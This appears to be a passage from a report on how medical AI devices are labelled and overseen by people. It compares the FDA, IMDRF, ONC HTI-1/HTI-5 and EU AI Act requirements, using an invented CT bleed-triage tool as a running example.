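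If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the labelling should explain how the person reading the output can tell which setting is active. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold on the CT tool so that the tool catches 95% of bleeds. Radiologists who don't know about the change will see more false alerts and may conclude that the software has got worse. If safe use depends on the hospital monitoring performance, the manufacturer should also supply instructions for the monitoring tools.

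The draft treats the manual as one part of the user interface, along with screens, alarms and training, and recommends giving people information when and where they need it. The FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, which fits the low rank of warnings among risk controls. The agency adds that a display meant to explain the model's reasoning could significantly mislead users if it is poorly designed.

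### International principles

*Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, also addresses what users should be told. Its ninth principle is that users should receive clear, essential information about intended use, benefits and risks, subgroup performance, training and test data, acceptable inputs, known limitations and how the model fits into clinical work. They should also be told about updates and have a way to raise concerns with the manufacturer. The seventh principle is that manufacturers should assess how well the human and the AI perform together, including the potential for over-reliance.

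The principles are practically identical to those that US, UK and Canadian regulators presented in 2021, according to Al-Faruque and Mezher's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025). Regulators from the same three countries added principles specifically on transparency in MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024).

A newer draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), comes closer to what an operator needs. It says manufacturers should make sure that users understand "what, if anything, is expected of them" to keep the device safe. It also recommends infrastructure that lets clinicians override the output, and suggests that manufacturers investigate frequent overrides. If a product contains a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, users should have information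 about that model and its limits. However, the draft's checklist of labelling elements, which is not meant to be exhaustive, has no entry for override or for the user's continuing duties, so a company that works from it could easily miss both.

The following table compares the rules for the matters that an operator is most likely to need during a shift.

| The operator's question | EU device law, section 23.4 | AI Act, Article 13(3) | FDA triage rule and draft guidance | IMDRF principles (2025) |
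|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am I the right person to use this? | Intended users, training, qualifications | Intended purpose | Intended user and training | Intended use |
| Does it work for this patient? | Patient groups, contraindications | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Patient population, subgroup results, limitations | Subgroup results, limitations |
| How do I check the output? | No specific entry | Human oversight measures | Meaning and intended use of the output | Interpretation, fit with clinical work |
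| What if it stops working well? | Measures to take | Circumstances that affect accuracy, maintenance | Situations in which it may fail, monitoring tools | Known limitations |
| Where do I report a problem? | Manufacturer and national authority | Provider's contact details | No specific entry | A route to the manufacturer |

None of these lists covers how soon a person must check the output. The omission wouldn't matter for most devices, but the risk from a triage tool depends largely on how long patients wait.

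### A stroke alert

The CT tool closely resembles a real product, ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in February 2018. ContaCT, made by the company Viz.ai, is software that looks for signs of a blocked large artery in CT images of the brain. According to Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a record of the FDA's decision, ContaCT notifies a specialist while the hospital's standard reading of the scan continues. A later version is called Viz LVO.

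The public documents differ slightly on who the user is. The intended use in the 2018 record refers to "hospital networks and trained clinicians". The FDA's announcement is narrower and names neurovascular specialists, such as vascular neurologists, or others with similar training. A hospital deciding whether a junior doctor may receive the alerts at night would find the announcement clearer.

Under the FDA clearance document for Viz LVO, notified clinicians are responsible for viewing non-compressed images on a diagnostic viewer, evaluating the patient and talking to the treating physician before making decisions about care. They must not use the software in place of a full evaluation, or rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis. These instructions are much better than "use clinical judgment", because a hospital could check whether a specialist opened the full images before acting.

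The wording suggests that alerts come with compressed images, so a specialist who is away from the hospital may see a version that isn't good enough for diagnosis. A manufacturer could design such a product to block transfer requests made through it until the user opens the full scan. The document instead makes this the specialist's duty, and the specialist may be in a hurry because the alert is meant to save time.

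These duties also begin only when the software notifies somebody. Imaging Technology News (2018) reported 90% sensitivity and specificity, so about one blockage in ten would produce no notification. The specialist would then have nothing to check, and the patient would depend on the standard reading. A hospital that relaxed its standard reading because the alerts seemed reliable would weaken the only check on the software's misses, even if every specialist followed the instructions.

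The evidence for the original product concerned accuracy and speed. The company compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 CT images. In a clinical study, the software notified the specialist sooner in more than 95% of cases, by an average of 52 minutes (range 6 to 206). That is a large gain in a stroke, but how much sooner the patient is treated depends partly on how long the specialist takes to do the checks in the instructions, which these figures don't include.

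### Two ECG products, one of them invented

Viz.ai also sells software that analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. As with the stroke product, the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN230003)* rules out using the results in place of a full patient evaluation. It refers readers to the labelling for the complete warnings and contraindications, so someone with only the public summary may not know every situation in which to disregard the output.

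The summary also mentions that users can "receive and toggle notifications" on a mobile device. If this means that individual clinicians can turn alerts off, the feature is sensible for a doctor who has gone home, but an alert could reach nobody while the hospital assumes that somebody is always receiving them. In that case, the instructions should say who has to keep notifications on, and the hospital should be able to see when nobody has them on.

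The FDA's draft guidance contains a fuller example, an invented clearance summary for software that screens ECGs for "Disease X". The software produces one of three messages. A positive result tells the clinician to seek further evaluation, and an ECG that fails the quality checks produces an error message. Both are clear. A negative result states that the disease is unlikely and that the clinician should use clinical judgment to decide whether further evaluation is necessary.

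The example contains numbers that would make the negative message more useful. Among 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease. The software finds 168 of them and gives 136 false positives. Of the 696 negative results, 32 are wrong, or about one in 22. A clinician who knew this could decide which patients with a negative result still need a heart scan. The indications for use state that a negative result should not rule out further evaluation in a patient at high risk, but the message does not include that sentence.

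The example also shows how a reader can miss an important exclusion. The validation study left out patients with pacemakers, but the document says this under the study's exclusion criteria, where a busy cardiologist is unlikely to look. The indications for use cover patients above the age of 22 with a recording from a compatible ECG machine and don't mention pacemakers. Unless the quality checks reject recordings from patients with pacemakers, a clinician who reads only the indications could run the software on a kind of patient that its developers never tested.

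The software calculates its performance every six months and, if performance has declined, automatically e-mails the hospital's administrator and the manufacturer. The e-mail does not go to the clinicians who use the output. If the CT tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it could miss about 25 extra bleeds before anyone received an e-mail.

### Reading, remembering and acting

Complete instructions help only if the operator reads and remembers them. The FDA's draft cites research in which model cards, a format for summarising a model's development, performance and limits, increased users' trust and understanding. It also cites a finding that appropriate transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. Better understanding is encouraging, but trust and willingness to use a device are poor measures of oversight, because a clinician who trusts the software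 more may check it less. To judge whether the information improves oversight, a manufacturer would have to measure how many of the software's errors clinicians catch with and without the information.

In the same draft, the FDA sets a better standard for manufacturers that rely on information to control a risk. They should show that users can find the information and apply it in actual clinical decisions. For the CT tool, the manufacturer could do this by holding the simulated reading session a few months after training, without reminding participants of the one-hour rule.

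The calculation for the one-hour rule shows why it matters at which step people drop out. With *c* as the proportion of cases in which radiologists follow the rule, the expected number of harmed patients a year was 5 − 4*c*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the radiologists read the manual, 80% of those remember the rule, and those who remember it follow it 90% of the time. Then:

**c = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36**

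and the hospital should expect about 3.6 harmed patients a year. If training raises the proportion who learn the rule from 50% to 90%, *c* becomes about 0.65 and the expected number falls to 2.4. If the worklist instead shows a countdown next to every unread scan, nobody has to have read or remembered the manual. With 90% of radiologists responding to the countdown, the number falls to 1.4.

This understates how often radiologists would comply with the manual, because some would read a scan within an hour without knowing the rule. It may also overstate the effect of the countdown, which people could learn to ignore. Still, moving an instruction from the manual to the screen removes two ways it can fail.

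A screen can hold only so much information. IMDRF's 2026 draft warns that complex output without clarification can impede decisions and overburden users, especially in emergencies. Someone reading scans at night mainly needs to know what to do next, so the study methods and training data can stay in the manual, where the hospital can examine them before it buys the product.

### Instructions for the CT tool

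The table below gives two versions of a short set of instructions for the invented CT tool. The vague version imitates a common style of warning. The usable version names a person and an action for each situation. The exclusions, buttons and times are also invented, and a real manufacturer would have to take them from its own tests and hazard analysis.

| Subject | Vague version | Usable version |
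|---|---|---|
| Reader | A qualified clinician should review the results. | The duty radiologist reads every head CT, with or without an alert. An alert is not a diagnosis. |
| Time limit | Clinicians should read unflagged scans promptly. | Open each unflagged scan within 60 minutes of its arrival. If you can't, phone the second on-call radiologist before the time runs out. |
| Excluded patients | Performance may vary in some populations. | Do not use the tool for patients under 18 or within 30 days of brain surgery. We have not tested it on them. Read their scans in order of clinical urgency. |
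| Override | Clinicians should exercise their own judgment. | If you see no bleed on a flagged scan, select "Alert not confirmed" and report what you see. If you find a bleed on an unflagged scan, phone the treating doctor, then select "Missed bleed". |
| Failure | Contact support if problems occur. | If the status bar is red, the tool is not checking scans. Read all scans in order of clinical urgency and phone the imaging IT desk. |
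| Reporting | Report incidents in line with applicable regulations. | Tell the radiology safety lead about every missed bleed by the end of your shift. The lead reports serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority. |

The usable version is longer, but a radiologist could read it in about a minute. It also commits the manufacturer to providing an "Alert not confirmed" button, a "Missed bleed" button and a status bar that turns red when the software stops. If the product has none of these, the manufacturer will discover the problem while writing the instructions, when there is still time to change the design.

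The hospital has to supply part of the instructions. A manufacturer can specify that a radiologist must read unflagged scans within an hour, but it doesn't know whether the hospital has a second radiologist on call or who its safety lead is. The manufacturer could leave marked blanks for these names and phone numbers and ask the hospital to fill them in before it starts using the tool. If the hospital can't name a second radiologist, it isn't yet able to use the tool as the manufacturer intends.

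Following most lines in the usable version also creates a record. The hospital can count the unflagged scans that radiologists opened after more than 60 minutes, the alerts they did not confirm and the bleeds they reported as missed. Somebody should compare the "Missed bleed" button presses with the final radiology reports. If radiologists find 40 bleeds on unflagged scans in a year but press the button only 10 times, the safety lead will underestimate the number of bleeds the tool missed by three quarters.

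## Model cards and system cards

Instructions for use describe a finished medical device and may contain little about the AI model inside it, which a different company may have built. Developers describe the model in a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed this short format in 2019 for stating what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. A system card also covers the software around the model, such as content filters, search tools and standing instructions. Companies use the two names loosely, and some "system cards" are mostly about the model.

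| | Instructions for use | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Manufacturer of the device | Developer of the model | Developer of the whole AI system |
| Object | A device with a stated medical purpose | A trained model, often with many possible uses | A model and the software around it |
| Main readers | Operators and hospitals | Other developers, researchers, buyers | Researchers, business customers, policymakers |
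| Legal force | Device law requires them | Usually voluntary | Usually voluntary |

A developer that leaves a known danger out of a model card may not have broken any rule, whereas a manufacturer that leaves it out of its instructions is probably breaking device law.

### Labels for hospitals

In 2020 Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published Model Facts, a one-page label written for clinicians rather than engineers. According to *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, a page by DIHI, the Duke institute behind the label, the first label described Sepsis Watch, Duke's software for predicting sepsis. That label warned staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because its developers had not tested it there. It also gave grounds for switching the model off, including clinical staff's concerns about its usefulness. It was vaguer about case review,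 telling clinicians to weigh the score with other clinical information.

The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems and technology companies, later produced a longer template called the Applied Model Card. The developer of a health product fills in fields for the intended use and workflow, the intended users and patients, settings in which the tool should not be used, known risks, training data, maintenance and funding. The developer also enters test results on usefulness, fairness and safety. A completed card doesn't mean that anyone other than the developer has checked the results.

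Buyers need the descriptions of the data as much as the results. Suppose the maker of the CT tool reports on its card that 92% of alerts were correct in testing. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity would achieve this if half of the test scans showed a bleed, producing 45 true alerts and 4 false ones per 100 scans. At the hospital in the running example, where 5% of scans show a bleed, only 37% of the same tool's alerts are correct. A buyer could work this out from the card only if it also gave the proportion of bleeds in the test data.

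### What US record software had to show

For a short time, US rules made a version of the model card compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified software to disclose 31 facts, known as source attributes, about the predictive tools they supplied.

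The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) sorts the attributes into nine groups: purpose, development inputs, the process for ensuring fairness, external validation, performance measures, maintenance, the update schedule, uses to avoid, and details of the tool and its output. One attribute directly concerned the human role, requiring the developer to state what part the tool should play in decisions, for example whether it informs, augments or replaces clinical management.

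Users had to be able to reach the attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The duty covered any predictive tool that the software company supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had built it, as ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains. ONC had also proposed requiring the software to indicate clearly when attributes from other parties were unavailable, but it dropped this requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A clinician who found no information about another company's tool might therefore not know whether anyone had supplied any.

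In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC encouraged clinicians to tell their hospital's leadership and software supplier, "show me the source attributes!"

### The removal of the requirement

In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the requirement. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven more, including the one that contained the source attributes. In a letter about the proposal, California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. American College of Physicians (2026) warned ONC that a lack of clarity about the tools could undermine clinicians' trust and increase the cost of liability. If ONC thought the existing scheme needed refining, the College wanted disclosure to depend on risk.

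ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that ONC had become much more cautious about the programme as a whole and removed only 14 criteria. But ONC still abolished the source attributes, as it had proposed. It also removed the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, which Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes as covering drift monitoring and risk mitigation. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

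Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this figure is for the entire rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

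ONC's argument about the FDA is weak because many decision-support tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is the only federal rule left for those tools. The Regulatory Review makes a similar objection about generative tools built on foundation models (general-purpose models such as large language models). It favors keeping the attributes, making them machine-readable and using them as one part of continuous monitoring.

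### Whether the cards change decisions

The observation that clinicians rarely opened the cards is more serious, because a card can't protect anyone unless someone opens it. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

However, a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. If a committee reads a card once and decides not to put a sepsis alert on the children's ward, the card has been useful even if no clinician ever opened it. Counting how often clinicians open cards would not measure this use.

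Neither side seems to have tested what buyers do with the cards. The model card research in the FDA's draft guidance concerned trust and understanding, not purchases. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving hospital committees the same product file with or without a card disclosing that the developer never tested the tool on patients like the hospital's. They would then count how many committees ask for a local trial or turn the product down. A similar test with clinicians would count how many wrong outputs they override.

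Even by reading a card carefully, a hospital can't learn how much its reviewers contribute. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before they are given. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%, approving 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These figures became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained government records through a lawsuit. The decisions concern payment, so they are weak evidence of how well clinicians check a diagnosis, but a hospital could keep the same kind of record for its own tools.

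Nonalgorithmic also notes that the vendors in the pilot earn part of their income from savings on denied requests, and calls this the kind of fact that the label was meant to reveal. The label may not have revealed it, however. The source attributes included a tool's funding source, which a developer could have disclosed truthfully without explaining how it makes money from the tool's decisions.

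With the federal requirement gone, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### The large AI developers' documents

Companies that build general models also publish cards, but they write them for all uses, and the parts on medicine tend to be short. OpenAI's August 2025 card for its open-weight gpt-oss models includes scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health. An AI grader marks each answer against criteria written by physicians. The score is the share of available points the model earned, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of its answers were dangerous. OpenAI also states in the card that the models do not replace a medical professional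 and are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease.

In its card for MedGemma, an open model for medical text and images first released in 2025, Google expects developers to validate and adapt the model for their own purpose. Google does not intend the raw output to inform diagnosis or treatment directly, and it asks for independent verification of the model's output.

Anthropic set out its requirement for human review in its usage policy rather than in a system card. Under the version effective September 2025, businesses using its models to give consumers medical guidance had to have a qualified professional review the content first. Microsoft's documentation for Text Analytics for health, a service that picks out medical terms in clinical text, rules out using it as a medical device or for clinical support.

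These documents make whoever deploys or uses the model responsible for checking its output. That is partly reasonable, since OpenAI can't know whether a hospital will use its model to summarise charts or to draft letters. But none of the four documents estimates how many of the model's errors a professional would catch or how long careful checking would take, so a company that builds a medical product on one of these models has to find this out itself.

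### From the model to the ward

Suppose the maker of the CT tool adds a feature that drafts the radiologist's report, using a language model rented from a large AI developer. The developer's card has a general health score and a statement that the model is not for diagnosis, but nothing on head CT reports. The developer may have noticed in internal tests that the model tends to drop details from long inputs, but not published this.

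The manufacturer tests the finished feature, finds that 2% of drafts leave out an important finding, and puts this figure in the instructions for use. It doesn't know that long inputs are the main cause, so it can't warn anyone about them. The hospital then condenses the instructions into one line on a training slide: "Check the draft before signing." As a result, the radiologist doesn't know the error rate or which drafts need the most attention.

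Then the AI developer updates its model. The new version is better at most things but leaves out an important finding in 4% of these drafts. Across 10,000 reports a year, omissions rise from 200 to 400. If radiologists catch half, the number reaching patients' records rises from 100 to 200. The manufacturer didn't initiate the change and may not know about it, so the instructions still list 2%, and the hospital's risk assessment is also out of date.

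Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate with the model's developer for advance notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version. A fixed version gives the manufacturer time to test its replacement, but developers eventually retire old versions. In 2024 Innolitics also asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be a sufficient safeguard in case a cloud provider changed its model without notice.

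Such a test needs many cases. With 100, the manufacturer would expect about two omissions before the update and four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it would expect about 20 and 40, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. The test cases also need to resemble the hospital's real scans, including the long and complicated ones.

Changes can also come from sources other than the AI developer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists updates to a product's prompts, information retrieval, guardrails and interface. Any of these could change what the radiologist sees without changing the model or its card.

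### A confidential file for the regulator

The FDA raised a possible remedy in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. A developer could voluntarily send the agency a "Foundation Model Device Master File", containing information about its model that the agency would keep confidential. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application, if the developer gave permission. FDA reviewers could read the file without the developer having to publish it or show it to each manufacturer.

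According to Hall Render, the file could include:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and the ways in which the model fails
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates
- whether audit logs are available

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the manufacturer must still evaluate the finished device. The maker of the report-drafting feature would therefore have to run the same tests as before. The file would help an FDA reviewer, who could read about the trouble with long inputs and ask for a test of that problem.

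This would repair only part of the chain. The manufacturer might be able to cite the file but not read it. The radiologist would learn about the weakness only if the FDA's questions led the manufacturer to discover it and change the product or its instructions. The file would also go out of date with the next update, so the commitments about updates may be the most useful item on the list. The FDA is separately asking how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

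The main objection is that developers may not take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI developer's business, and a detailed list of failures could be awkward in a lawsuit. Developers whose models do worst on health tests would have the least reason to take part. Innolitics is more hopeful. It thinks openness could help a developer stand out, because manufacturers will prefer a model that makes their own products easier to clear. That seems plausible if several models are about equally good and manufacturers can switch between them, but less so if one model is clearly better or a manufacturer has already built and tested its product around a particular one.

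None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The file would also help only with products that need the FDA's permission. The maker of a note-writing tool that the FDA doesn't regulate would have no application in which to cite the file, so a hospital that wants to know when the model behind its notes has changed will need the vendor's written promise to tell it.

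## European law: duties on manufacturers and hospitals

In the European Union, human oversight of most medical AI will become a legal duty on 2 August 2028. Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires hospitals to appoint those people and equip them for the task. Neither article defines "effectively". A proposal from December 2025 could largely remove medical devices from the Act.

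### Which medical AI counts as high-risk

Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine it before sale. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6, 2025), every device in classes IIa, IIb and III needs a notified body, but most class I devices don't. Most AI devices are in class IIa or above, so most are high-risk, almost certainly including the CT tool.

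The guidance leaves out devices that a hospital makes and uses only in-house, because under certain conditions they don't need a notified body. If a university hospital trained its own bleed detector and ran it only on its own patients, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply, even if the detector missed as many bleeds as the commercial CT tool, 50 a year. The Coordination Group acknowledges that in-house AI carries inherent risks and has promised further guidance. Software that isn't a medical device, which probably includes many note-writing tools, doesn't become high-risk by this route either.

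High-risk products are subject to both the Act and device law. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. Manufacturers can use one risk management process, one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws, and the device's usual assessment procedure also covers the AI requirements.

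The Act uses "operator" for companies and organisations, including the manufacturer and the hospital. It describes the radiologist as a person to whom the hospital has assigned human oversight.

### Article 14: what the manufacturer must provide

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. A manufacturer can provide for oversight by building measures into the product, where technically feasible, or by identifying measures for the hospital to carry out. In the CT tool, the timer that moves overdue scans up the list is a built-in measure, and the one-hour rule is a measure for the hospital.

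Manufacturers may use either kind or both, if the measures suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. This alone would let a manufacturer leave nearly everything to the hospital, but Article 9, on risk management, ranks safer design first and information and training last, much like ISO 14971. The Coordination Group thinks manufacturers could treat oversight as a risk control under the same ranking. A manufacturer that could easily build the timer but only prints the rule would therefore need to justify that choice.

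The manufacturer must also supply the system in a way that lets the overseer do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows how each applies to the CT tool.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the CT tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misses one bleed in ten, and see when it has stopped checking scans |
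| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a scan without an alert may still show a bleed |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that only about 37% of alerts at this hospital are correct |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Report "no bleed" on a flagged scan, or read the scans in a different order |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it safely | Switch off the alerts and return the worklist to its normal order |

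The ability concerning automation bias is the weakest because it requires only awareness. A manufacturer could argue that a training slide and an on-screen reminder are enough, even if radiologists catch no more of the tool's errors afterwards. Experiments would be needed to show how far awareness changes behaviour, and the Act doesn't require any on this point.

The power to disregard or reverse an output is more concrete, but it is limited when the output is a place in a queue. A radiologist can dismiss a false alert in seconds, but if the alert has already pushed another patient's scan back by half an hour, nobody can reverse that delay. For this power to be useful with the CT tool, the radiologist needs to be able to reorder the queue before the delay happens.

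The manufacturer also has to design how the system stops, because Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state". If the CT tool just stopped sending alerts, every scan would look unflagged, and radiologists might not realise that the software had checked none of them. The Coordination Group says the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person intervene in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk. A stop button that works at any moment is therefore not always the safest design, and the manufacturer has to address this in its risk assessment.

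Article 14 specifies how many people must check an output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Medical AI has no such rule, so a check by one radiologist can be enough.

### Article 26: what the hospital must do

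Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the text, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must:

- use it in accordance with the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions
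- suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay
- report serious incidents immediately, to the manufacturer first
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell affected staff and their representatives before using the system at work

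The requirement for authority is probably the most useful of these. A junior radiologist who sees the CT tool malfunctioning at night needs permission to switch it off, or at least the phone number of someone who can. "Necessary support" could also be important. If it includes enough time to read the scans, a hospital with one radiologist and 200 unread scans may be breaking the law, however well it trained that radiologist. But the hospital is still free to organise its own resources, and the article sets no staffing level.

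A hospital's legal duty to monitor an AI system depends on the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions only recommend that hospitals monitor performance, the duty is about as vague as that recommendation.

The duty to suspend has a similar problem. At 90% sensitivity, the CT tool should miss about four bleeds a month. If staff find eight missed bleeds in one month, sensitivity may have fallen to 80%, at which eight would be typical. But a tool that still had its original sensitivity would also miss eight or more by chance about once every year and a half, and suspending it would deprive nearly 40 patients a month of an early alert. The Act doesn't settle whether eight missed bleeds are enough to justify suspension, so the manufacturer and the hospital should agree in advance on the number that would.

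Six months of logs would be enough to investigate a recent incident, but not to compare this winter with last winter. If the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may not control the logs. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs of medical AI to record what the reviewer did with an output, whereas logs of remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified each result. A hospital could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to work out how often its radiologists corrected the CT tool.

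Patients gain little directly from Article 26. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but only if the system is on a separate list, Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before using a system has a similar limit. If the CT tool is high-risk only because of device law, a hospital that uses it has neither duty under the Act.

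### How effective oversight has to be

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people overseeing a product must catch, and it isn't clear that the manufacturer has to measure that share at all. Suppose two manufacturers sell software that drafts radiology reports, and both products leave out an important finding in 200 of 10,000 drafts. Radiologists using the first product catch half of the omissions, so 100 remain. The second product shows a checklist of findings next to each draft, and radiologists catch 90%, so 20 remain. Both manufacturers could say that people can effectively oversee their product, and Article 14 gives a notified body no threshold for rejecting the first one.

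The requirements for accuracy are stricter than those for human oversight. Article 15 requires manufacturers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it, along with the metrics, in the instructions for use, but no provision requires them to declare what share of errors reviewers catch.

Manufacturers arguably have to measure this anyway. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that a system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 14, and the tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Coordination Group also lists human oversight among the things manufacturers have to validate. On this reading, a manufacturer would have to set a target before testing, such as reviewers catching 80% of omissions, and then show that real clinicians reach it.

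The stricter reading of Article 14, under which oversight must work in practice, seems better, since an override button prevents no harm if nobody presses it at the right moment. The opposing argument relies on the article's wording, which concerns whether people *can* oversee the system and makes preventing or minimising risks the *aim* of oversight. On that reading, a manufacturer could pass by showing that the override button works and that the manual explains it. The stricter reading still lets the manufacturer choose the threshold, and two notified bodies could disagree about whether 50% is acceptable.

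The law has to be somewhat vague because it covers software for marking exams and for reading brain scans. No single rate for catching errors would make sense for both, so the EU leaves the details to technical standards.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard that deals with Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and collected public comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to a page by the German engineering association VDE, human oversight was originally going to be part of prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. This is why the draft standard on AI risk management still refers to prEN 18229-1 for oversight.

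The new draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and DIN notes that it isn't specific to any sector. Its table of contents lists three types of oversight measures: reviewing results afterwards, intervening when an alert appears, and monitoring continuously. For the CT tool, these might be a monthly audit of missed bleeds, a radiologist responding to the red status bar, and someone watching the worklist throughout the shift.

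Several headings address problems that Article 14 leaves open. One covers the time people have to react, which would be an hour or less for unflagged scans. Others cover overloaded overseers and situations where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. A clause on measures that the manufacturer hands to the deployer includes limits on residual risk, which might stop a manufacturer from passing a large risk to the hospital just by adding a line to the manual. Separate requirements cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and reaching a safe state.

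The most promising heading is "Testing for automation bias", because it goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires. A suitable test would plant known errors in the CT tool's output and count how many the radiologists catch. Its value would depend on whether the manufacturer must reach a pass mark and whether the radiologists work under realistic time pressure.

The standard is voluntary, but it could have considerable influence because once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well, leaving comments for the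 next version. If they do this with prEN 18229-3, the first edition may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

### The 2026 amendments

Late standards are also the main reason the duties start in 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 and kept these devices under the Act.

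The regulation also requires the Commission to reduce overlap with device law by specifying, by 2 August 2027, which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 manufacturers need not meet. The Commission can exempt them from a requirement only where device law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The regulation provides for delegated acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block. Some accounts of the deal instead describe these decisions as implementing acts, which normally go through a committee of national representatives.

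The Commission may trim Article 14 of the AI Act, but not Article 26. Trimming Article 14 would be hard to justify because, although EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce use errors, its list of contents for the instructions does not include how to review or override software output. Risk management and quality systems are more obvious candidates because the requirements in the two laws are much the same.

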